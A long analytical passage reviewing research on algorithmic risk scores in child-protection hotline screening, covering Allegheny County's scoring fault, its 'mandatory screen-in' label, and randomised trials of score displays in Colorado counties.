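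The assessed scores could make screeners' overrides look more corrective than they were. Staff may have updated the records after the call, so some apparent corrections could reflect information that nobody had when the screener made her decision. An investigation is also one of the most likely ways for the county to learn who else is involved with a family. If investigators found an adult with a serious history and the recalculation included that person, the assessed score would rise *because* the screener had screened the referral in. The original score would then look too low, and her decision would count as a corrective override. This could account for some of the smaller gaps between the two scores, but it is unlikely to explain the larger ones if De-Arteaga and colleagues are right that such changes had little effect.

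The percentages in the two papers by De-Arteaga and colleagues are also not directly comparable. Both cover the same months and describe similar exclusions, but the later paper has twice as many referrals, and its screen-in rate after the launch is 57 percent, compared with about 45 percent in the earlier one.

### How much the number itself moved decisions

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. After adjusting for the facts of the referral, they found that each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of a screen-in. At that rate, two otherwise similar referrals with displayed scores of 1 and 20 would differ by about 15 percentage points. A more realistic difference of two to five points in score would change the chance by 1.6 to 4 percentage points. That is a small change for any one family,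 but the county receives nearly 15,000 referrals a year.

If this link came entirely from screeners responding to the score, a score that was three points too low would reduce a family's chance of an investigation by 2.4 percentage points. But screeners also respond to the facts behind the score. A father's criminal record raises the score and also worries a screener who finds it herself, which makes the score look more influential than it is. The fault biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because it gave low scores to families whom staff had good reason to investigate.

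Before the August 2016 launch, when staff could not yet see scores, they were already more likely to screen in referrals with higher assessed scores, according to the regression in the 2022 paper. The launch did not measurably strengthen this relationship once the highest-risk referrals, which could carry the mandatory label, were excluded. The effect of each point changed by −0.002 from an original 0.064, with a confidence interval of −0.026 to 0.023, so an increase of about a third is still possible. An effect of the display would also be hard to detect in this analysis because it uses the assessed score, while staff saw a different number. When the researchers gave more weight to referrals with high scores, they did find a stronger relationship after the launch.

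In Cheng and Chouldechova's data on Black and white children, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with a 0.6 percentage point increase in the screen-in rate during the fault, or 1.2 percentage points after allowing for the direction of the error. After the fault ended, when scores were correct between February and December 2019, the increase was 1.9 percentage points.

If screeners had followed the scores blindly, a one-point difference should have made as much difference to their decisions when the scores were wrong as when they were right. The larger difference after the repair suggests that much of the agreement between staff and the tool came from both having the same facts. But the county had also introduced version 2 two months before the fault ended. That version used the allegation and set default decisions, both of which would make screen-ins follow the score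 more closely, and their effects can't be separated from the repair's in these data.

The best hint of a pull comes from a more flexible model in the 2022 paper, which lets the chance of a screen-in vary freely with the gap between the shown and assessed scores. Screen-ins became more common as the gap widened in either direction, though for scores that were too low, the increase levelled off at a gap of about five points. An increase when scores were too low is the opposite of what a pull would produce, and it fits the idea that these families were in more danger than their scores indicated.

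When the score shown was too high, larger overestimates went with more investigations, as one would expect if the score influenced screeners. This estimate is imprecise because the researchers had few large overestimates. In their main model, overestimates also had the strongest effect for families with low assessed scores, which they say might indicate some automation bias. A screener handling a fairly unremarkable referral could plausibly be swayed by seeing a 9 instead of a 4.

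However, if inflated scores had led staff to screen in many families who didn't need an investigation, social workers should have accepted a smaller share of these families for service. The share stayed roughly the same as the gap widened. Something that the assessed score did not capture may have justified the extra screen-ins, or there may be too little data to show a decline. The Allegheny data are compatible with the displayed score having either no effect on screeners or a modest one. Distinguishing between these would require varying the displayed score independently of the family.

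### Why staff corrected low scores more than high ones

Cheng and Chouldechova found that a score that was too low was associated with a difference of 12 percentage points in the expected direction, while a score that was too high was associated with a difference of only 3.7 points. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Staff may find it easier to spot a score that is too low, or they may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

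The explanation about spotting errors is plausible given how the fault worked. When missing history made a score too low, the evidence against the score was in the county's records. A screener who opened them might find two earlier removals and wonder why the tool had produced a 7. When a score was too high, there was often no such evidence. A screener could find a missed record that would have lowered the score and not realise that it mattered, because nobody had told her which records lowered a score. She would need to notice that the family's history was not bad enough to justify a 16, which requires a good sense of what a 16 normally looks like.

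Screeners also have reason to fear missing a child in danger. If a screener closes a referral and the child is then badly hurt, her decision will probably come under scrutiny. An unnecessary investigation harms the family too, but the harm is less visible. Allegheny's screeners mainly resisted scores that were too low, but people in other jobs can do the opposite. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. In cases of violent crime, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. This makes it doubtful that people are simply bad at noticing inflated scores.

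Cheng and Chouldechova add that people in laboratory studies tend to move their predictions towards a machine's advice, which could make scores that are too high "sticky". This tendency can't explain the difference on its own, because it should make low scores sticky as well. It would have to combine with one of the other explanations. For example, a screener who already tends to investigate when in doubt may readily accept a high score.

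The scores shown to screeners were about one point too low on average, with roughly half too low and a quarter too high. If the high scores were two points too high, the low ones must have been nearly three points too low. After the repair, each additional point was associated with a screen-in rate 1.9 percentage points higher. At that rate, a score three points too low should reduce the screen-in rate by about 6 percentage points, and a score two points too high should increase it by about 4.

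The observed differences were 12 and 3.7. This calculation is rough because it combines different periods and assumes the size of the overestimates. Staff may have corrected the high scores about as much as the errors deserved, but their response to the low scores looks too large. The most likely reason is again that those families had more problems than even a correct score would have shown. If so, the uneven pattern is weaker evidence about the screeners' psychology than it seems.

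### Staff who had never worked without the tool

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the AFST existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might have helped them, since they were used to reading the records and forming a view without a score, and asked whether people hired later would do as well. The question matters for other agencies too, because any agency that adopts a score will eventually have a hotline staffed entirely by people who have never worked without one.

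Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary or occasional staff, who handled a quarter of the referrals. The three groups saw similar scores and similar proportions of wrong scores.

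Junior screeners followed the shown score slightly more closely than senior screeners did. Their screen-in rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each additional point in the shown score, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, the rise was about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior screeners. Junior screeners also screened in fewer referrals overall. At a shown score of 13, about the average, their rate was roughly 6 percentage points lower than that of senior screeners after adjustment.

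Temporary staff responded to the score about as much as senior screeners did, even though many of them had little experience of any kind. This makes it harder to conclude that people who learn the job with a score come to depend on it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior staff may have trusted their own judgment more, while temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to rely on it, but they couldn't test this. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced screeners. If those cases were worrying in ways that the data don't record, senior staff would screen in more of them regardless of the score.

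The groups hardly differed in how they handled scores that were too low. Among referrals without the mandatory label, senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose score was too low than one scored correctly. The gap was 15 points for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff, and chance could easily explain the differences between groups. This suggests that screeners did not need experience working without the tool to go against it when it was wrong. But junior staff worked alongside colleagues who had that experience, and may have learned from them how to read the records. This learning would end if those colleagues left, so Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high staff turnover to preserve the knowledge through training.

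They also say they studied how closely decisions followed the score, not whether the decisions were good. Junior screeners who follow a correct score more closely may be making better decisions than their senior colleagues.

### The records behind the score

The fault corrupted the data as they entered the model but left the records intact. A screener who looked up the records would see the correct history, even if the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason staff could make up for the errors.

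If the screener had seen only the score, or a summary of the same data the tool had used, she could have compared it only with what the caller said. That would have been little help when the family had a long history and the caller was vague. A screener can check a score properly only if she has a source of information that isn't affected by the same error. An agency that closed off the records once it had a score, perhaps to save time or protect privacy, would lose this check and notice no difference on days when the tool worked.

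Access to records helps only if staff have time to read them. Cheng and Chouldechova report that a screener takes 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle a call, from collecting the information to finishing the report for the supervisor. That leaves some time to search the records, though perhaps not to read everything about a large household. Supervisors have only minutes for each decision, so they may have depended heavily on what the screener had found.

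The county also can't be sure that every screener looked at the records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), written by two of the tool's developers and a co-author, describes how screening worked before the launch. The county expected staff to review the records systematically but could not confirm that they did. Screeners also did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations. Without that feedback, a screener who doubted a score could not have found out whether she was right, and she would have struggled to tell a run of bad scores from a run of unusual families.

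The lack of reasons on the screen could have made matters better or worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that listing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault. A screener who had just read about four earlier investigations would have noticed a line showing zero. But she might also have relied on the list as a summary and stopped opening the records, in which case the false zeros would have misled her through both the score and the list. The outcome would probably depend on whether she read the records first and could use the list to check the tool, since seeing the list first might make her feel that she had no need to read them.

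## The "mandatory screen-in" label

Because of the fault that distorted Allegheny's scores, many referrals that should have had the "mandatory screen-in" label did not, and a few others had it by mistake. These errors give researchers some evidence of the label's effect apart from that of the score beside it. Like a colour or a thermometer, the label displays a score, but it also carries an instruction to the screener and makes the referral harder to close.

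### What the label adds to the number

The label required a placement score of at least 18, but the score shown to the screener could come from either the placement model or the re-referral model. Suppose the Dixons score 19 for re-referral and 17 for placement, and the Eatons score 14 for re-referral and 18 for placement. The screener sees a 19 without the label for the Dixons and an 18 with the label for the Eatons.

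A screener who knows the rule can infer that the Dixons' 19 is a re-referral score, because a placement score of 19 would have triggered the label, and that the Eatons' placement score is 18. Since re-referral only means another call to the hotline, she has a good reason to take the Eatons' lower number more seriously, even if nobody has told her to. Staff who screen in more labelled referrals may therefore be deferring to an instruction, but they may also be sensibly using the label as information about the risk of removal.

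The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states on its web page that the allegations in a call with this label "must be investigated", but its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) says that the label only sets the default and does not require anyone to screen in the call. The summary's description is closer to what staff did.

### How often staff followed the label

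De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff screened in 66 percent of the referrals that showed the label between August 2016 and December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova report 63 percent for December 2016 to July 2018. Allegheny County reports 61 percent for December 2016 to November 2018, which it calls the concurrence rate. In its 2024 summary, the county's DHS also cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the labels, which implies a screen-in rate of about 75 percent.

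The rates are lower in the studies that run later, so staff may have become more willing to set the label aside, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The county's period starts in the same month as Cheng and Chouldechova's and is only four months longer. If both had counted the same kinds of referral, and labels had appeared at a steady pace, the rate in those four months would have had to be about 51 percent to bring the average down from 63 to 61 percent. More likely, they counted different referrals. Cheng and Chouldechova left out those over which staff had no discretion, such as reports about families already under investigation, while the county doesn't mention any exclusions.

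Some published screen-in rates cover all referrals that qualified for the label according to the corrected data, whether or not it appeared. For August 2016 to December 2017, the rate is 71 percent in the 2020 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues and 77 percent in their longer 2022 paper, which used a larger set of referrals with a higher overall screen-in rate. Neither rate measures how often staff followed the label, because the fault hid it on 1,958 of the 2,849 qualifying referrals (69 percent) in the later paper.

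Even a correct concurrence rate doesn't measure the label's effect, since staff would have screened in many of these families anyway. Whether the screen-in rate rose or fell after the launch depends on the baseline. In the developers' historical data, which go back to 2010, staff had screened in 75 percent of the referrals that would have received the label, so a rate of 61 or 66 percent looks like a decline. But according to the 2020 paper, staff screened in only 58 percent of qualifying referrals in the 19 months before the launch. The later baseline is better because state law changed at the end of 2014, more reports came in, and the county began to investigate a smaller share of them.

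### Before and after the launch

The regression in De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 paper estimates a separate change for qualifying referrals. The change in the general relationship between scores and decisions was close to zero (−0.002 for each point). For qualifying referrals, the coefficient was 1.170 (95 percent confidence interval 0.985 to 1.355), which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.2 (roughly 2.7 to 3.9).

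This doesn't mean that the odds of an investigation tripled for qualifying families. The ratio compares their change with the change for everyone else, and the two groups moved in opposite directions:

| | Screened in before launch | Screened in after launch | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified for the label | 65% | 77% | × 1.8 |
| Did not qualify | 61% | 49% | × 0.6 |

Dividing the first change by the second gives about 2.9, and adjusting for month, screener and type of allegation raises it to 3.2. On the regression's scale, nearly half of the effect comes from the drop among referrals that didn't qualify. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute that drop to the county's limited capacity for investigations. If staff investigate more of the highest-risk families, they have to close more of the other referrals.

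The timing suggests that the tool caused the change. The screen-in rate for qualifying referrals jumped in the month of the launch and stayed high, whereas screen-in rates at each score had been similar in 2015 and the first seven months of 2016. The 2020 paper adds that the county's policies did not appear to change at the time. The county's evaluation summary contradicts this, listing several changes that came with the tool, including new rules on which families needed a field screen. Screeners also began to recommend a decision, having previously mostly gathered information for supervisors. One of the new rules called for a visit to any family with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. Such families would tend to have high scores, although the county notes that staff rarely used the rule.

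The rise also varied among screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked separately at seven screeners who had each handled at least 500 referrals before the launch and 500 after it. The group became more likely to screen in qualifying referrals for investigation. The increase was especially large for one screener who had seldom screened them in before, and so had more decisions that the label could change.

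### Labels shown by mistake

Referrals that were given the label by mistake should show most clearly whether screeners follow it against their own judgment. Staff screened in 57 percent of these referrals, compared with 66 percent of all labelled referrals. The 2020 paper interprets the difference as a sign that staff could tell when the label was wrong.

There is very little evidence for this, because only 41 of the 932 labels in the 2022 paper were wrong. With 41 referrals, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of nine points.

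Comparing the 57 percent with the figure for other labels shows whether staff resisted wrong labels more. Testing whether a wrong label made staff more likely to investigate requires comparing families with a wrong label to similar families with no label, as the 2022 regression does. Its coefficients are 0.721 for a wrong label and 0.174 for a score that was too high, which usually accompanied a wrong label. Together they come to 0.895, an odds ratio of about 2.4.

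The p-value for the combined estimate is 0.02, so if wrong labels and inflated scores made no difference, a result at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 50. De-Arteaga and colleagues had set their threshold for statistical significance at 0.01, so they don't count this result as significant. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of very roughly 1.2 to 5, which ranges from a small effect to a very large one.

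The results of social workers' visits to these families support the same conclusion. Among screened-in referrals, those with a wrong label had less than a third of the odds of being accepted for service or having a closed case reopened, compared with similar correctly scored referrals. This suggests that some of the investigations were unnecessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the results as a hint of automation bias, and that caution seems appropriate because the finding rests on a few dozen families at most.

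The fault usually lowered scores, so it isn't an obvious cause of labels that shouldn't have been there. Some may have come from later changes to the records. For example, the label might appear because a screener lists a man with a serious history as the alleged perpetrator, and the investigator might then find that he has nothing to do with the family. The recalculated score falls below 18, and the label looks like a mistake. Such corrections would raise the screen-in rate among "wrong" labels even if screeners weren't deferring to the label, and would also explain why social workers found little to act on.

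### Labels that went missing

Referrals whose label was missing provide far more data, and they seem to show that the label made no difference. In the 2022 paper, staff screened in qualifying referrals at the same rate whether or not the label appeared. In the 2020 paper, the rate stayed roughly constant even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. That paper reports a rate of 66 percent for labelled referrals and 71 percent for all qualifying referrals, so staff must have screened in a slightly higher share of the families whose label was missing.

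However, the two groups of families differed, because the fault tended to hide the label on referrals of families with long histories. Among screened-in referrals with the same assessed score, those with a missing label and a score displayed too low had about three times the odds of being accepted for service or having a closed case reopened, compared with qualifying referrals that the screen displayed correctly. If these families were in more danger, staff should have investigated them more often, so equal rates could mean that the missing label reduced the number of investigations.

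The regression is meant to separate these effects, and its estimate for the label is small. A missing label has a coefficient of −0.220, which corresponds to about 20 percent lower odds of investigation. But 86 percent of the referrals with a missing label also had a score that was too low, and such scores have a coefficient of 0.530. The two coefficients add up to 0.31, so staff were still more likely to investigate these families than those whose referrals were displayed correctly. In the more flexible version of the model, the estimated effect of a missing label is larger, at −0.373, or about 31 percent lower odds.

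By these estimates, most of the relative increase after the launch also occurred among qualifying referrals that did not show the label. The coefficient for qualifying referrals was 1.170. Subtracting 0.220 for a missing label leaves 0.950, which reduces the odds ratio from 3.2 to 2.6. In the flexible model, it falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The subtraction depends on the regression having adjusted properly for the other differences between these families, which is doubtful, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole 3.2 to the label.

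De-Arteaga and colleagues find it surprising that the rate rose so much when the fault so often hid the label. They point out that most of these referrals still showed fairly high numbers. They also suggest that the tool may have drawn screeners' attention to the kinds of history it counts. The label could have contributed to this, since a screener who has seen it on several families with earlier removals may recognise the next such family without it. Comparing labelled with unlabelled referrals would miss this effect, because the label would have influenced her decisions about both.

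### The number beneath the label

If staff treat the "mandatory screen-in" label as an instruction to investigate every referral that carries it, it may not matter whether the score beside it is 18 or 20. Cheng and Chouldechova examined 1,494 labelled referrals and concluded that the score was no longer significantly associated with the decision once a referral had passed the threshold.

Their estimates don't settle whether the number still influenced screeners when a referral carried the label. After all adjustments, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the screen-in rate of 2.3 percentage points among labelled referrals and 0.9 among unlabelled ones. The estimate for labelled referrals isn't statistically significant because it is much less precise. There were only about a ninth as many of these referrals, and their scores could only be 18, 19 or 20. The 95 percent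 interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.8 percentage points, so the number may have had no influence on these referrals, or more than it had elsewhere on the scale.

Before adjustment, each point was associated with a difference of 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor reduced this to 3.0, and also adjusting for the facts of the referral reduced it only slightly more. One possible reason is that the supervisors who were more willing to override the label happened to handle more of the referrals that scored 18.

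Staff also seem to have corrected low scores less when the label was present. Screen-in rates for referrals whose score was too low and for correctly scored ones differed by 2 to 6 percentage points among labelled referrals, depending on the screener's experience, and by 14 or 15 among unlabelled ones. But labelled referrals left much less to correct, because they already showed at least 18 and so could be at most two points too low. The smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the label stopped staff thinking.

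### Families on either side of the threshold

Researchers often study a rule like this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below the threshold with cases just above it. If families with placement scores of 17 and 18 are nearly identical but staff investigate many more of those at 18, the label is the likely reason.

De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a regression discontinuity design, which would compare cases just above and just below the threshold for the label, but decided that it didn't suit the Allegheny data. The design works when the underlying risk changes smoothly, so that chance largely decides which side of the threshold a case falls on. The inputs to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) often change in steps. One family might be above the threshold because it has had one more child removed than a family below it, and a screener could reasonably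 treat that as important whatever the screen showed.

Referrals with placement scores of 17 and 18 would also often differ in the number displayed, as well as in the label. A researcher could avoid this by using only referrals with a re-referral score of 20. The screen would then show a 20 whether the placement score was 17 or 18, and only the label would differ. The families might still differ, so this would not solve the problem of the uneven inputs. No one appears to have published such a comparison for Allegheny.

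### The word, the approval step and the high number

A labelled referral differed from an ordinary one in several ways. The screener saw the word "mandatory", which implies that the decision has already been made. The screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral. The displayed risk score was at least 18. Any of these differences could have led staff to investigate more often.

The approval step could have influenced even a screener who ignored the word "mandatory". Some of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS, and some felt pressure to follow it. But the step probably changed less than it seems to, because supervisors already made the final decision on every referral. With the label, a supervisor who agreed that a family needed no investigation had to override a default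 instead of approving the screener's recommendation.

There is also some evidence that the high number itself influenced decisions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave more weight to high-scoring referrals, they found that the launch strengthened the link between scores and decisions. But the increase associated with qualifying for the label was about the same however they weighted the referrals, so the number is unlikely to account for all of it.

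The data can't separate the effect of the word "mandatory" from that of the approval step, because screeners never saw one without the other. The effects of the label and the number are easier to separate, but the fault usually changed both. Of the 1,958 referrals with a missing label, 1,682 also showed a number that was too low. Of the 41 with a label that should not have appeared, 33 showed a number that was too high. The best evidence for the label's separate effect would come from the 223 referrals that showed the correct number but lacked the label they should have had. This could happen when the re-referral score supplied the number and the fault lowered only the placement score. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't give a separate screen-in rate for this group.

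The county's redesign in November 2018 might have shown whether the word "mandatory" affected how often staff screened in these referrals, because it dropped the word but kept the approval step. However, the new model and the repair of the fault came at about the same time, so any change in the rate could have had several causes.

The low-risk label introduced in the redesign is closer to a label with no approval step, because screeners could override it without a supervisor's explicit approval. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, note that at first it applied to only about 4 percent of referrals. It also pushed staff towards closing referrals, which they may resist for reasons unrelated to approval, so comparing it with the high-risk label would not isolate the effect of the approval step.

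The same working paper offers indirect evidence that the label and its approval step mattered. Before the launch, staff were 9.8 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral with a score of 19 or 20 if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 9.6 points, apparently because staff screened in more of the high-scoring referrals about white children. The gap at lower scores did not change significantly. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that the protocol for high-risk referrals played an important role, which makes sense because a default that applies to every family leaves less room for treating families differently. But a very high number might have had the same effect without a label. The scores in this analysis also come from the latest version of the model, so screeners saw a lower number and no label for some of the referrals counted as 19 or 20.

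## The Colorado trial: a number without an instruction

Allegheny's strongest label put an instruction on the screen beside the score, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed decisions. In one of Colorado's largest counties, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 and no instruction. Grimon and Mills tested that screen in a trial that randomly assigned whether a team could see a family's scores. This avoids the main weakness of the Allegheny studies, where families whose screens differed also tended to differ in other ways.

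### What the team saw, and when

When a worker entered the referral's number, the screen showed the highest score of any child on the referral most prominently, at the top left. In the example that Grimon and Mills reproduce, that score is 17. A panel on the right lists each child's score (16, 15 and 17), and a chart at the bottom left gives the two-year removal rate at each score, from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at 20.

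Unlike Allegheny's screeners, these workers could see at once whether a high score belonged to one child or to the whole household. They could also convert the score into a probability. The screen didn't show the reasons for a score, although staff knew what kinds of records the model used and that it didn't use the current allegation. No score triggered a required action, and workers faced no professional consequences for not using the tool.

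Most referrals went to a team that met the next weekday morning. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor, and about 170 workers took a turn during the trial. One member looked up the family's records while another typed notes into a shared document. After someone read the hotline's account of the allegation aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team talked until everyone agreed on a decision, and much of that discussion took place after they had the score.

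### Score or no score

The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden when the household first entered the trial. That assignment stayed the same if someone reported the household again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals between 1 November 2020 and 29 March 2022.

Teams looked up every referral in the same way and wrote "No Score" in their notes when the scores were hidden, so the routine of consulting a computer probably doesn't explain the results on its own. For 11 percent of the children whose scores should have been visible, the team tried to look up the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the control group. They weren't randomly selected, so this is only supporting evidence, but it suggests that outcomes changed only when teams could see the score.

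The original plan required someone on the team to check the score, but in practice managers only encouraged it. The notes record a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available, and the share was about the same for high and low scores. Grimon and Mills compared all families whose scores were available, including those whose scores the team may never have opened, with all families whose scores were hidden. If seeing the score had an effect, their estimates probably understate it.

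The trial was planned with four groups, listed in its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economists' experiments: no tool, a score with an explanation, a score alone, and an explanation alone. The explanation would have listed the factors that raised or lowered the score, and teams could have altered a factor to see how the score changed. Comparing the last two groups would have shown whether teams needed a number at all. The researchers expected the extra groups to be too small for firm conclusions. They never ran them because the partner organisation asked, for practical reasons, to cut the trial to two groups.

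In the end, the trial compared only one display with no display, so its results can't show which format works best. Grimon and Mills call for research on how agencies present this kind of information.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

To measure harm to children, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. They combined six measures into a harm index, among them admissions with an injury, visits involving drugs or alcohol, and emergency visits that better care might have prevented. These are some of the differences between children whose scores were available and those whose scores were hidden:

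| Outcome | Difference when scores were available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | −16% | 0.585 |
| Child in the worst 1% of the harm index | −60% | 0.004 |

Injury admissions fell from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, a reduction of 21 percent. That estimate is rough, and there may be no effect at all, because the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of roughly 43 percent to an increase of 2 percent. The result for the harm index is a little firmer. Grimon and Mills specified its six components in advance, but not how to combine them. They tried several other combinations and got similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. The analysis that found a 60 percent reduction in the worst outcomes was not in their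 plan, so I would give it less weight than its p-value alone would justify.

An early version of the study reported larger effects. Its abstract, in the American Economic Association's 2024 conference programme *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, puts the fall in injury admissions at 32 percent. It also states that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring children and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn the second finding. It was marginally significant (p = 0.098), and it disappeared without the 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

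In the current version, teams screened in about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the scores. They screened in high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and the tool barely changed this. A team that simply deferred to the score would have used its limited investigations on the highest-scoring children, screening in nearly every child with a 20 and hardly any with a 5.

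The flat relation between scores and screening decisions has plausible explanations. The decision often depends on what the caller alleges, which the score leaves out. Many high-scoring children also had an open case already, and the agency had investigated 30 percent of those with the highest score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff screened in higher-risk referrals at higher rates even before they had a tool. A flat average could still hide some deference to the score if some teams followed high scores and others reacted against them.

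If teams investigated no more children and no more high scorers, the improvement must have come from which children they chose. Among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, which suggests that teams were better at recognising who could safely go without a visit. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children whom teams with the score screened in, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

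The change was largest at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Grimon and Mills conclude that a rule like Allegheny's, which forces teams to investigate the highest scorers, might have helped teams without the score but would have added little for teams with it. Their estimate is imprecise, but it is a reason to doubt that staff need an instruction to take a high score seriously.

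### What changed in the discussions

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams typed as they talked. When scores were available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of reconstructing a family's history, which left them freer to ask what had changed since the last report.

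The screen layout may have contributed by listing a score for every child, which would prompt teams to discuss each one. Part of the increase could also come from note-taking, since someone recording several scores might write "older child" to show whose score is whose. A screen showing only the highest score would have helped settle this, but the trial didn't include one.

The benefits were concentrated in harder referrals. Harm fell where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and hardly at all elsewhere. The pattern was similar for referrals discussed for 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit. This fits the idea that the score was most useful to uncertain teams, but doesn't prove it, because these children also had more harm to prevent.

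None of this shows that the size of the number mattered. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any score, high or low, might have worked by drawing attention to the family's history. In that case, a colour or a written reminder to check the records might have worked as well.

### Low scores and Black children

The most direct sign that teams responded to the number itself comes from a small group, Black children with below-median scores. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in these children than other children with below-median scores. With the score, they screened in both groups at similar rates. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led teams to compare these children with other low-risk children, when they might otherwise have relied on a stereotype.

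Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23, or about 14 decisions at the trial's average number of children per referral. Across all scores, the tool reduced screen-ins of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is also imprecise. There was no detectable increase in harm among low-scoring Black children when teams investigated fewer of them, but an increase could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

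If the effect is real, it could be deference to a low score, a sensible correction, or both. Teams did not record a decision before seeing the score, so the trial can't show how many changed their minds.

### The percentages nobody discussed

The chart of removal rates was meant to help staff interpret the score. According to Grimon and Mills, workers knew that risk rises much faster near the top of the scale, but they appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, not the probability beside it.

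Recordings from another Colorado county suggest the same thing. Douglas County began a randomised trial of a similar tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide*, a page by the tool's developers. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, next to a chart of placement rates. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues analysed transcripts from this trial covering 207 referrals. In these transcripts, teams discussed the score but not the percentages.

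One team, unsure whether to investigate, opened the score and found an 8. On a scale of 20, an 8 looks middling, and the members thought it matched their own uncertainty. But in Douglas County, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of placement within two years. The chart would have shown the team that the predicted risk was low. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

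A team could have used the chart to agree on a level of risk that warranted a visit, but none did. Eiermann and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the score was far more prominent than the percentages, and the percentages differed only moderately in the middle of the scale. Making the percentage the largest item on the screen would help distinguish between these explanations. The results from the two counties show that displaying a probability to staff does not ensure that they use it.

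The same score can also mean different risks in different counties. A score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of placement in Douglas County and a 48 percent chance in the county that Grimon and Mills studied. A worker who moved between the two counties and discussed only the score would have no reason to notice the difference.

### How Douglas County's teams handled disagreement

Douglas County's teams discussed the referral and reached an initial view before they opened the score, which was later than teams opened it in the larger trial. They accepted scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which they questioned one. When a score didn't match, they looked for something wrong with it. In one exchange, a worker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to stick with 8. One team screened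 out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old problems behind it.

This habit limits how much a score can change a team's own judgment. It also means the team won't notice a wrong score that agrees with a wrong decision.

Eiermann and colleagues found two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker returned to the child's lacerations, which the team could not confidently explain, and argued for reconsidering. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling that referral and propose a single investigation. In both cases staff used the score as a reason to re-examine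 the allegation, which is better than just obeying it.

Another team decided to screen out a referral but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". The display contained no instruction, but the workers inferred one from what they expected a supervisor to do. An agency can therefore turn a plain number into something like a mandatory label without changing the display.

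Across the recorded referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between score and decision. The estimate is imprecise enough to be inconclusive. It is compatible with odds of a screen-in at a score of 20 anywhere from about a seventh to three times the odds at a score of 1. A lack of relationship also wouldn't show that scores had no effect, because the effect depends on what teams would have decided without them.

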